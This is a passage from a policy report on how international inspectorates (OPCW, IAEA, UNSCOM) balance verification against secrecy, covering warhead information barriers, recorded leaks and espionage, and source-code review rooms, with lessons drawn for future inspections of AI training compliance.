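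The feeding unit is still covered, and someone could have hidden a small reactor under the cover, so the company has to reassure the inspectors. It might raise the bottom of the cover to show that a single narrow pipe runs from the unit to the main reactor. If the inspectors are still not satisfied, it could let one of them look at the unit from the doorway, too far away to read any settings.

The inspectors can now report that they found no mustard gas at the points they sampled, and that the equipment and quantities fit the declared business. They cannot rule out a small batch made months ago in glassware that has since left the site. Full access to the catalyst would not have helped them much in detecting such a batch, so the company has protected its secret while barely weakening the inspection.

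The site may still have revealed confidential information. An inspector might see an empty catalyst drum that nobody thought to cover, or a technician might mention that the reactor shuts down every six weeks to change the catalyst. Escorts can object to an inspector's question, but that doesn't help once someone has answered it.

### When the machine is the secret

The catalyst is easy to hide because inspectors can check the plant without seeing it. In a uranium enrichment plant, however, the secret is the equipment they need to check. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate out the lighter isotope, uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium with about 3 to 5 per cent of this isotope, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, and the same machines can produce both. Owners guard the centrifuge design for commercial reasons and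 because a stolen design could help another country build a bomb.

The United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands worked on this problem in the early 1980s with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Their joint effort was the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. One possibility was to keep inspectors out of the halls where the centrifuges ran and have them measure only the uranium going in and coming out. The check rests on simple arithmetic, because the plant neither creates nor destroys uranium-235:

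*P* = *F* × (*f* − *w*) ÷ (*p* − *w*)

Here *F* is the weight of uranium fed in, *P* is the weight of enriched product, and *f*, *p* and *w* are the percentages of uranium-235 in the feed, product and waste. An operator who feeds in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium at 0.71 per cent, and declares product at 4 per cent and waste at 0.3 per cent, should have about 111 kilograms of product and 889 kilograms of waste. If inspectors find only 100 kilograms of product, about 11 kilograms are missing.

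The calculation covers only the uranium that inspectors know about. An operator could secretly feed in extra uranium, enrich it further and take it away, and the declared figures would still balance. Inspectors therefore need to see inside the hall, where they might notice additional pipes or containers.

The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. A limited number of times a year, inspectors may ask to enter the hall without warning, and the operator must let them in within about two hours. They follow an agreed route and look mainly at the pipework. Two hours is long enough to hide a sensitive component but too short to rebuild the pipes that connect the centrifuges. This works better than the long delays in a challenge inspection because the project chose a period that helps an honest operator much more than a dishonest one.

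Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende and said it was protecting its own technology. The IAEA wanted to see more, and the disagreement became public in 2004. Late that year, the two sides reached a compromise that let inspectors see the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges themselves.

The compromise kept the centrifuge design secret and left the inspectors with a workable check, though a weaker one than they had wanted. They could still measure the uranium and check how the pipes connected the machines, but they could not judge by eye what kind of centrifuge Brazil was using. That would have helped them estimate how much uranium the plant could enrich, and so better judge whether it could process more than Brazil declared. Critics also feared that countries with worse records would demand the same concession.

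### Switching off the computers

Managed access could protect some of a data centre's secrets well. Staff could remove papers, cover the labels on network cables and let inspectors choose racks of chips at random to confirm what kind they are. The computers are harder to protect this way, because they hold most of the evidence in an AI inspection. Part X allows a host to cover computers, log them off and turn off anything that displays data, on the assumption that the evidence of a violation is elsewhere on the site.

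In the earlier example of a cap on training, if the company logged off its chips, inspectors could still count them but could not tell what the chips had been used for. At Resende, inspectors could tell from the uranium how far the plant had enriched it, regardless of what the centrifuges looked like. But the product of a training run is a file of weights, which is what the company most wants to hide.

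The rules on exits would also work badly, because a drive holding the records of a training run fits in a pocket and inspectors may not search people as they leave. Staff could instead delete the records during the 39 hours or more before the team got inside.

A company that switched off its computers would still have to make every reasonable effort to show compliance another way. Part X suggests lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look in from the doorway, but neither would show what a chip had computed the month before.

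## How did nuclear inspectors check warheads they were not allowed to see?

In nuclear disarmament, as in a data centre, the object that would prove compliance can be secret. Suppose a country has agreed to dismantle 100 warheads. It shows inspectors a sealed container and says one of the warheads is inside. If the inspectors take its word, the country could dismantle a dummy and keep the weapon, but if they open the container, they learn the weapon's design. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* calls absolute confirmation a fool's errand for this reason and says inspectors must accept some uncertainty.

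Governments have so far avoided the problem by counting larger objects. To comply with START, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the United States cut the wings off B-52 bombers and left them in the Arizona desert for Russia to see, according to Mobility Engineering's *How to Dismantle a Nuclear Bomb*. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that past treaties covered warheads only indirectly, through counting rules. No treaty has yet used a device that checks whether an object is a warhead, although researchers have been building such devices for more than thirty years.

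### From the detector to the green light

The plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a warhead give off gamma rays and neutrons, some of which pass through a container. A detector can sort the gamma rays by energy to show what the material is. The same readings can also reveal how much material there is and how the designers arranged it, which nuclear powers regard as highly secret. An information barrier is a device that takes the readings but shows inspectors only an agreed answer. It typically works in four steps:

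1. The host's staff put a detector next to the container.
2. The readings go to a processor in a sealed case that blocks radio signals.
3. The processor compares the readings with a standard that both sides have accepted.
4. A green light comes on if they match and a red one if they don't, and the device deletes the readings.

The standard can be a set of thresholds. Russian weapons scientists in Sarov used this approach in a device called the AVNG, which they built under a contract with American laboratories. One light shows whether plutonium is present, another whether there is more than two kilograms of it, and a third whether it is weapons grade, with less than one part of plutonium-240 to ten of plutonium-239. The scientists demonstrated the device in June 2009 on samples whose contents they knew. The table shows the lights that three of the samples should have produced, and Kondratov,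 Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that the pattern was correct every time.

| Sample | Plutonium present | More than 2 kg | Weapons grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, isotope ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, isotope ratio 0.07 | Green | Red | Green |
| 1 kg, isotope ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

Thresholds are hard to set because, as Mayhew and colleagues point out, a narrow range can reveal design information, while a wide one makes it easier to pass off other radioactive material as a warhead. Even an object that produces three green lights could be a lump of weapons-grade plutonium that was never part of a weapon.

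Other devices compare the container with a template, which is a recording from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, describe a prototype that sorts about 262,000 gamma rays into 12 energy bands. It then calculates a score for the difference between the new measurement and the template:

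*χ*² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*

Here *M* is the new measurement's count in a band, *T* is the template's count in that band, and Σ means adding up the results for all 12 bands. If the template has 10,000 counts in a band and the new measurement has 10,100, the band adds 1 to the score. A count of 10,600 would add 36. Glaser, Barak and colleagues suggest a limit of 30 for the total score in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020). A genuine item would exceed that limit by chance about once in 1,000 measurements. They measured the same 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, and it passed every time. This shows that the method gives steady results, but real warheads of one type differ slightly in age and manufacture, so the two sides would have to negotiate the limit.

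The template has to come from a real warhead. Inspectors could pick one at random from missiles in service, since a country would take a great risk by arming its missiles with dummies. The host then has to store the template securely for years, because it contains the secret the device is supposed to protect.

### Why both sides have to trust the same box

The host needs to be certain that the device cannot leak anything, by design or through a fault. Specialists call this certification. The inspectors need to be certain that the light reflects a real measurement and that no hidden switch can turn it green, which is called authentication. These needs conflict because a device that the inspectors bring could contain a concealed recorder, and one that the host provides could be rigged. If either side has the device to itself for an hour, the other has reason to check it again.

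Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and START, inspectors used their own radiation detectors. For warheads, the host has to supply the equipment because protecting the design takes priority, according to *Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001). Gaining the inspectors' confidence is then harder than protecting the design.

In the early 2000s, American hosts showed Russian visitors to the United States a green light as confirmation that some weapon components were real. One of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, as Alexander Glaser recalls in Princeton University's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). The American authorities had certified the device for use on a classified object with foreigners present, but the visitors had no way to authenticate it.

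At Sarov the roles were reversed. The American observers followed the measurements by telephone from a conference room, away from the AVNG, and watched a video of them in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the Russians an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it on the screen. They also asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. These checks were good evidence that the video was recent, but they could not show what was inside the electronics.

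### Joint design, simple parts and random choice

The most common remedy is to design the device together, so that neither side has to accept a machine it doesn't understand. The Americans knew the AVNG's specifications and had discussed its parts and test results with the Russians for years. The device also had an open mode, which displayed the full readings for unclassified samples. *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, explains that the computer taking the measurements received no signal indicating which mode was in use, so it should have treated a secret object the same way as a test sample, provided the Russians had built it as agreed.

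The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) relied more on tamper-proofing. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed it between 1999 and 2001. A steel plate divides the sealed case, with one processor handling the secret readings and another communicating with the operator. Once the secret measurements begin, the processors can exchange only numbered codes, each of which stands for a fixed message. Inspectors can have the device calculate a short digital fingerprint of its software and compare it with the fingerprint from an identical machine they know to be sound. The metal in the case's welds has a random crystal pattern, so a ten-minute scan can show whether someone has replaced the case or drilled into it.

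This careful design still had gaps. Weber, Strother and colleagues note in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the instrument that sorted the gamma rays was outside the protected case, and that the software check did not cover a programmable chip inside it.

Kütt and Glaser concluded that the devices were too complicated to trust. They built theirs around an Apple IIe home computer, whose main chip has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one. Experts have mapped the chip's whole circuit, and its makers in the 1970s were unlikely to have hidden a switch to defeat a warhead inspection that nobody had yet planned. The prototype still needed newly built circuit boards to run the detector, and inspectors would have to check those too. Glaser and colleagues later proposed storing the template on a punched card and publishing the card's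 fingerprint. Inspectors could then confirm at every visit that the host was using the same card, without being able to read the template.

Random selection helps when checking a device would damage it or reveal its secrets. If the host builds ten identical devices, the inspectors can pick one at random to measure the warhead and take the other nine apart. A host that rigs one device has a one in ten chance of having it chosen for the measurement. If it rigs two or more, the inspectors will take at least one of them apart. The method fails if the inspectors cannot recognise a rigged part, or if the host can swap the chosen device before the measurement. It also leaves the device used on the warhead unexamined, since the host is unlikely to hand over a processor that has held secret readings.

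### What the joint projects achieved

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the IAEA sought a way for the agency to monitor plutonium and uranium from weapons programmes while the material's shape or composition was still secret. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, says in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the three considered verifying that the objects were warheads but decided against it because of security concerns. They settled for checking that a sealed container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass. This narrower check was sensible, because plutonium under permanent monitoring cannot be used in a weapon, whether or not it came from one.

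The working group reported in 2002 that it had found no technical problem that would prevent such inspections. Russia and the United States had been close to a model agreement in November 2001, but the Bush and Putin administrations were less interested than their predecessors and ended the initiative. Mayhew and colleagues also blame the loss of political momentum, but add that the parties had not resolved how to authenticate the equipment. The AVNG demonstration came seven years after the initiative ended. Shea and Rockwood, in *Nuclear Disarmament*, argue that the draft agreement could still be the basis for a real one.

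Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007, the first of its kind between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They built two information barriers to a joint design and tested them in June 2009 on an imaginary bomb called Odin. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two countries' paper on the project, reports that the device confirmed the material on all four occasions, and that both teams were highly confident they had met their obligations.

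The inspectors could not establish that the object was an Odin bomb, a difficulty the two governments called the initialization problem. Once the inspectors had accepted a container as genuine, they could track it with seals and cameras, but they could use the information barrier only to confirm that the right material was inside. Documents about the bomb's history helped a little, though the host had supplied them. The information barrier's parts were easy to exchange so that inspectors could ask for replacements and examine the originals, but they did not authenticate the host's equipment during the exercise.

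A later exercise took place in December 2010 at a British weapons site under stricter security. The hosts refused to explain how the container was built, and the inspectors could not work out whether someone might deceive the detector. The project tested its device on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. Norway and the United Kingdom reported in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) that the device could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but they still described it as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

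### Comparing two warheads without recording either

The two sides have less to argue about if the inspection device never records the secret. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes a method based on this idea, which comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The method compares a test object with a warhead that both sides already accept as genuine.

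A beam of neutrons passes through each object and forms bubbles in a bank of detectors behind it. These bubbles would normally form an image of the warhead, so the host preloads the detectors with the negative of that image. Suppose a real warhead produces 1,000 bubbles at one spot and the agreed total is 5,000. The host secretly puts in 4,000. If the object is genuine, the inspectors find about 5,000 bubbles at every spot, so they learn nothing about the design. If a dummy lets through enough neutrons for 1,300 bubbles, they find 5,300 there and know something is wrong.

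A dishonest host could load one bank of detectors to match a dummy. To guard against this, the inspectors choose at random which bank goes behind which object. The host has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, but only a 3 per cent chance of escaping it in five rounds in a row. Glaser (2015) therefore put the inspectors' confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

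The 2014 paper's results were calculations, but *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) showed experimentally that such detectors could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. GlobalSpec reports the objection that inspectors cannot examine the detectors or watch the host load them. Assigning the detector banks to the warheads at random partly answers this, because a badly loaded bank may end up behind the genuine warhead and expose the cheating. It doesn't help if the supposedly genuine warhead is also a dummy, so the initialization problem remains. Mayhew and colleagues add that such methods are complex and unfamiliar to the people who would have to negotiate them.

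### Advice for AI negotiators

Proposals to check AI with sealed chips and cryptographic proofs use similar ideas, and in 2026 several writers drew on the history of arms control to warn against expecting too much of them. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) argue that domestic and international politics have been the main obstacles to nuclear verification, and they expect the same for AI. They advise technical experts to prepare now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and to avoid planning around the worst case.

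They also complain that AI writers often confuse two kinds of inspection. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme is not being used to make weapons, while arms control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons. An AI agreement might need both, but an example from one does not show that the other would work.

The end of the Trilateral Initiative supports the view that politics matters most. The technical record supports that view less, because according to Kütt and Glaser no device has ever satisfied both a host and an inspector. Governments that badly wanted a treaty might have accepted an imperfect device, but none has had to make that choice. By April 2026, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia had expired without a replacement.

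*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) starts with an earlier failure to agree on inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government chose its number based on how much doubt it would tolerate and how much spying it feared, not on a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

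Daley expects AI to make this bargain harder. Better analysis would help inspectors detect a hidden training run, but it would also let them infer more secrets from the same records. A host might respond by releasing less, and politicians on the other side could use the remaining doubt to demand more. Daley also warns that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. A country that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to accept monitoring, even if the monitoring device leaked nothing.

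## How often have international inspectorates leaked or been used for spying?

Most known cases involve the OPCW, the IAEA, or the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched for banned weapons in Iraq in the 1990s. Staff have disclosed confidential information, outsiders have stolen it, governments have passed on reports they received in confidence, and at least one intelligence service has used inspections as cover for spying. No publicly known case involves the proven loss of a company's trade secret, but such a loss would also be the hardest kind to notice.

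### How many chances there have been

The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 (OPCW, 2015). It planned 241 a year until the pandemic and carried out 200 in 2024, so the total is now above 4,000. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari).

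Most OPCW visits expose fairly little. The OPCW (2025) reports that 137 of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 were at plants making chemicals on none of the three schedules, and took about eight inspector-days each. The 42 inspections of Schedule 2 sites, such as the thiodiglycol producer, took about 18 inspector-days each. According to the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), inspectors have used chemical analysis at an average of ten Schedule 2 inspections a year since 2006. A few dozen inspections a year therefore carry most of the risk to industrial secrets, so the total of 4,000 inspections overstates how thoroughly the regime has been tested.

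### Staff who disclosed secrets

The best-documented breach by inspectors concerns the OPCW's investigation of an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. A fact-finding mission went to Syria in April 2018. Its final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine, which had possibly come from two gas cylinders found at the scene. Al-Bab's *Leaked OPCW documents* (2019) explains that the Syrian government and Russia rejected the findings, and that their supporters said the OPCW had manipulated the evidence.

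In May 2019, a website critical of the OPCW published an internal engineering assessment of the cylinders. It concluded that someone had more probably placed them by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would have made it less likely that the Syrian air force was responsible. The OPCW opened an inquiry under its Deputy Director-General, Odette Melono, who told member states that two outside investigators had helped her (Melono 2020, *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*).

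The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the two suspects Inspector A and Inspector B. Inspector A, who wrote the assessment, had helped the mission from its command post in Damascus without being a member of the team. The team leader told him not to contact outsiders about the cylinders. He asked university professors to study the cylinders anyway, and wrongly told the professors that the OPCW had officially engaged them. He met them abroad while on leave and gave them a USB drive that he said held only public material. Investigators found documents and images on the drive that the OPCW had classified as "highly protected". He had also sent the professors drafts from a personal Gmail account and shown his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it.

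Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018 but kept discussing highly protected information about Douma with its staff, including some not entitled to it. The inquiry judged that both men had committed deliberate and serious breaches. Both refused to cooperate, and the investigators lacked the evidence to find that either had put the document online.

The disclosures to the professors and colleagues are therefore reasonably well established, although the OPCW was investigating two of its own critics. It has not been established who gave the assessment to the website. The men's supporters regard them as whistle-blowers, but one dissenter rejected that label in an account circulated by the United Nations (2020). He expressed high regard for the OPCW but wanted science and engineering to settle the dispute over Douma.

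The harm was to the OPCW's credibility, because Russia and Syria could cite the document against the report. The organisation stood by its findings, and its investigators attributed the attack to the Syrian armed forces in January 2023. After the inquiry, it required all staff to take confidentiality training and declare each year that they understood their duties. It also began to review its rules. The inquiry's report mentions no penalty for either man.

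The OPCW's strictest handling rules did not stop an employee, Inspector A, from carrying files abroad on a USB drive. The OPCW discovered the breach because an assessment appeared on a public website. If Inspector A had quietly sold the files instead, investigators might never have had a reason to look at the drive.

### Theft by outsiders

A few days after the Douma attack, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the boot to intercept Wi-Fi traffic and login details. Dutch military intelligence caught them on 13 April 2018, seized the equipment and put them on a plane to Moscow. The Dutch government disclosed the operation that October. Russia denied the accusation and called the trip routine.

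At the time, the OPCW was examining the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Dutch investigators found that the officers had planned to travel on to Switzerland, where the Spiez Laboratory analyses samples for the OPCW. When several places hold the same secret, an attacker can therefore choose the least secure one. The equipment the Dutch seized establishes the attempt, but nobody has shown that the officers got any data. It is also unclear whether an earlier team had tried the same thing unnoticed.

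A company would not have learned any of this from the OPCW's annual report. The OPCW (2019) covers confidentiality and security in 2018 in two short paragraphs, without mentioning the GRU or giving the number of breaches. It is somewhat franker in later reports. The 2023 review describes extremely advanced cyberattacks aimed specifically at the organisation, and the report for 2024 describes a high volume of phishing and malware tailored to its staff. The OPCW does not say in either report whether any attack succeeded.

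The OPCW limits what a successful cyberattack could reach by keeping its more sensitive confidential files on a network with no internet connection, though the less sensitive ones are on a network that has one. Physical security has been weaker. In December 2021, Kurdish demonstrators protesting against Turkey forced their way into the headquarters. There is no public evidence that they took any files. The OPCW finished rebuilding the entrance lobby in 2024 and said it still needed €6 million of work to meet the UN's minimum security standards.

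In November 2012, a group calling itself Parastoo published stolen contact details for more than 100 experts who had worked with the IAEA and urged them to support an inquiry into Israel's nuclear activities. The IAEA confirmed the theft and said the details came from an old server that it had already shut down. Yukiya Amano, then its Director General, said there was no sign that the hackers had taken confidential inspection data. No country is known to have lost a nuclear secret in the theft.

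A more serious loss emerged in 2022, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian officials had used confidential IAEA papers from the early 2000s to prepare answers to inspectors' questions. It said the papers were in a large archive of nuclear documents that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Iran rejected the accusation. The IAEA said in a May 2025 report that it had conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents, and its Director General, Rafael Grossi, repeated this publicly in June. The agency has not explained publicly how Iran got them, so the source could have been a hacker, an employee or another government.

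This theft helped the inspected country rather than a competitor. A host that knows what inspectors suspect can prepare its story or remove evidence from the right building. The case also suggests how long a theft can stay hidden. Well over a decade passed between the date of the papers and the first public reports, and the papers came to light only because another intelligence service stole them from the thief.

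### Governments that receive the reports

An inspectorate that has to share secrets with its member governments relies on them to keep those secrets. The OPCW counted 40 confidentiality incidents between its review conference in late 2018 and October 2022. Almost all occurred because a government had sent confidential material in a way the rules did not allow. There were 17 in 2020, when the pandemic moved much of the work online, and seven in 2021. According to the OPCW's report for 2024, errors by governments in handling confidential information fell from 25 to 10 after the organisation trained national officials.

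These figures measure carelessness better than harm. Most of the incidents were probably handling errors, such as sending a sealed letter by the wrong courier, with no sign that anyone else read the contents. The figures also mostly cover material sent to The Hague, where OPCW staff can see how it arrives. If a government official copied another country's declaration for a local chemical company, the OPCW would have no direct way of knowing. It can ask governments how they protect the information it sends them, but by mid-2022 only 123 of the 193 members had replied.

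Wide circulation has made the IAEA's restricted reports on Iran easy to leak. The agency sends them to its member states every few months, and journalists often have them within hours. The reports give the number of centrifuges at each plant and the quantity of uranium in stock, and a private company would regard similar figures about its own factory as confidential. The November 2011 report, which had a long annex on suspected weapons work, was on an American research institute's website before the IAEA's board had met to discuss it. So many officials receive these reports that the agency has little chance of finding out who leaked one.

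Leaks have also exposed the terms of an inspection. In 2015, Iran and the IAEA made a confidential arrangement for inspecting Parchin, a military site where the agency suspected past work on nuclear weapons. That August, the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of the arrangement. Under the draft, Iranian staff would collect the samples and supply photographs and video. American opponents of that year's nuclear deal took this as proof that Iran would inspect itself. Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, replied that such statements misrepresented the agency's work and that he was legally obliged to keep the arrangement confidential. The following month, the IAEA confirmed that Iranians had taken samples at Parchin, under procedures it had agreed to and monitored.

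The leaked text was therefore broadly right about who would handle the samples but left out much of what the agency did to check them. Amano could not publish the rest without breaking his promise to Iran. The leak did not end the inspection or the nuclear deal. Its source is still unknown and could have been a government or someone inside the agency.

### Inspections as cover for espionage

UNSCOM is the strongest evidence that a government can use an international inspectorate to spy. The UN Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its inspectors and much of its equipment, and gave it intelligence about where to look. Iraq hid material and moved it ahead of inspections, so from 1996 UNSCOM also used scanners to listen to Iraqi communications. Scott Ritter,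 an American inspector who resigned in 1998, later described this eavesdropping and said the United States had taken control of it.

In January 1999, The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that American intelligence had used UNSCOM to collect information on Saddam Hussein's security forces. In March, the Post described a second operation. It said the American technicians who installed the relay system for pictures from the inspectors' remote cameras had hidden antennas in it to pick up Iraqi military communications, without telling UNSCOM's leaders.

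The United States almost certainly gathered intelligence through UNSCOM, since American officials confirmed much of the story to reporters, mostly anonymously. They said the purpose was to help the inspectors find weapons. Richard Butler, who headed UNSCOM, denied that it had spied for any country. Both accounts could have been sincere, because a recording of Saddam's bodyguards could help an inspector find a missile and also help a foreign air force find Saddam. Reports that the United States used the material to choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998 are plausible but less well established.

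The affair ended UNSCOM. Its inspectors had left Iraq just before the bombing, and Iraq, which had for years accused them of spying, never let them return. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. The commission's head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them information in return. These reforms addressed the main weakness, but an inspector could still secretly work for someone else.

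Iran has made similar accusations against the IAEA with much less proof. In 2010, Iran barred two inspectors, saying they had written a false report about missing laboratory equipment and disclosed it early. The agency stood by the report and said it had full confidence in both inspectors. In January 2012, after the murder of Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at the Natanz enrichment plant, Iran told the UN that the killers might have used information from IAEA interviews. That September, Iran's nuclear chief, Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, suggested that saboteurs had infiltrated the agency. His evidence was that an inspector had asked for an unannounced visit to the Fordow enrichment plant just after explosions cut its power lines.

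Iran's accusations against the IAEA became more serious in June 2025. Iranian media published papers that Iran said it had obtained from Israel. The media claimed the papers showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later killed. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites within days, and Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency. In July, an Iranian lawmaker said officials had found suspicious chips in inspectors' shoes. IAEA head Rafael Grossi rejected the charge that an agency report had led to the war and said the report contained little new information.

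Nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed that the papers are genuine or that the chips existed. Israel also had other ways to learn the names. The Security Council had published two of them in a 2007 sanctions resolution: Abbasi-Davani, who survived a bomb attack in 2010, and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who was assassinated in 2020. This doesn't prove that the IAEA never leaked a name, but when a fact is available from a public list, a stolen archive and an inspector, an enemy's later use of it is weak evidence of where it came from.

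Hosts can spy on inspectors too. Diplomats told the Associated Press in 2011 that the IAEA was investigating whether Iranian officials had tampered with phones and laptops that inspectors had left unattended. The agency did not publish any finding of tampering. Such tampering could have exposed information about other countries' sites as well as Iran's.

### Why few known leaks may not mean few leaks

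The proven cases involve Syria, Iran and Iraq, and the secrets were mainly political or military. For companies, the most direct evidence comes from the Confidentiality Commission, the OPCW body that settles disputes over breaches of confidentiality. The OPCW (2016) said that nobody had asked the Commission to resolve a dispute since its creation in 1997. In 2024 it was still practising on invented cases, and *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (Melono, 2024) described it as ready to act "if called upon". There is no public sign that it has heard a real case since.

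That is mildly reassuring, because a company that had lost a valuable process would have had a strong reason to complain, and chemical industry associations have worked with the OPCW for decades without publicly proving such a loss. But only the company's government could have taken the case to the commission, and that government might have settled the matter privately or decided that a quarrel with another member was not worth the trouble. The OPCW's annual totals also don't distinguish a misdirected letter from a stolen process, so they could include a serious incident without showing that it was serious.

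People who leak for political reasons usually want an audience, which is how the Douma assessment and the Parchin draft became public. Someone who steals a trade secret wants the theft to stay hidden. The buyer can pass off the process as its own research, and the victim may notice only that a competitor's costs have fallen. Former inspectors make theft harder to trace, because a few of them could use what they remember in a new job without copying a file. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 people and their maximum tenure at seven years, so about 14 would leave each year if they all stayed that long.

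A rough calculation shows how much depends on detection. Let *r* be the share of inspections that leak a trade secret and *d* the share of those leaks that become known. If inspections are alike and independent, the chance of having no known case after 4,000 of them is:

(1 − *r* × *d*)<sup>4,000</sup>

This falls to 5 per cent when *r* × *d* is about 0.00075. If every leak became known, a clean record would therefore be good evidence that there had been no more than about three. The evidence weakens quickly as detection gets worse:

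| Share of leaks that become known | Leaks that a clean record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| All | About 3 |
| 1 in 20 | About 60 |
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |

Nobody knows the value of *d*, but it is probably low for secrets that inspectors remember or quietly copy. That doesn't make 300 leaks likely. Companies keep their most sensitive papers on site and cover equipment that inspectors don't need to see, so many inspections may have exposed little worth stealing. The clean record may be due as much to these precautions as to the inspectors' discretion, and it doesn't show how well the OPCW would have protected secrets that companies never let it see.

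## What do source-code review rooms and antitrust clean teams show?

Software companies have shown secret source code to outsiders, including some who worked for foreign governments or competitors. These outsiders usually work in a review room, where they can read the code on the owner's machines but may not copy it. Companies planning to merge use a clean team, a small, isolated group that sees the other firm's sensitive data and passes on only approved summaries. An AI inspection could borrow from both methods, but much of the protection they provide depends on courts and contracts, which have little power over an international inspector.

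### Huawei's code in an English town

Huawei, a Chinese company, sold equipment to most of Britain's large phone and internet networks, and the British government worried that China might use the equipment for spying or sabotage. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Staff there tested Huawei's products and read their source code, the instructions programmers write.

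Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, while Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed the work, according to ITPro's *Huawei kit contained flaws of 'national significance', NCSC reports*. This protected Huawei by keeping its code inside a Huawei company, but it also meant that Huawei employees were judging their own employer. A parliamentary committee heavily criticised the centre in 2013, according to the Taipei Times (2016), and the government set up an oversight board the next year. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

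The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) describes a centre with 38 closely vetted staff at the end of 2018. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it, typically for six months. One recruit failed the vetting and had to leave. The centre had just moved to a new building, which both British and Huawei security teams had approved.

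The staff sent their findings to the NCSC, the British network operators and Huawei. In 2018 they evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems. These reports were also sensitive, because an attacker could exploit any flaw Huawei had not yet fixed. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so Huawei let a foreign spy agency learn the weak points of products it sold around the world. No leak of Huawei's code through the centre is publicly known.

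The centre's most serious difficulty was showing that its staff had read the right code. Network equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that other software builds from the source code. To check that the two matched, the staff had to rebuild the product from the code they had read and compare the result with the file that Huawei shipped. Huawei's process for building software was too disorderly for this. Earlier builds left old material behind, and some tools could turn the same code into different files. After eight years of reviews, the board still could not be confident that the code in Banbury was the code running in British networks. The board blamed poor engineering, and the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

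The situation had improved by the end of 2020. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* says that Huawei had supplied eight product builds whose code the centre could link to the shipped product, and had promised the same for every network product it sold in Britain from that December. An AI inspector would also need to link code to product, because reading a company's training code proves little unless other evidence shows that the code produced the model in question.

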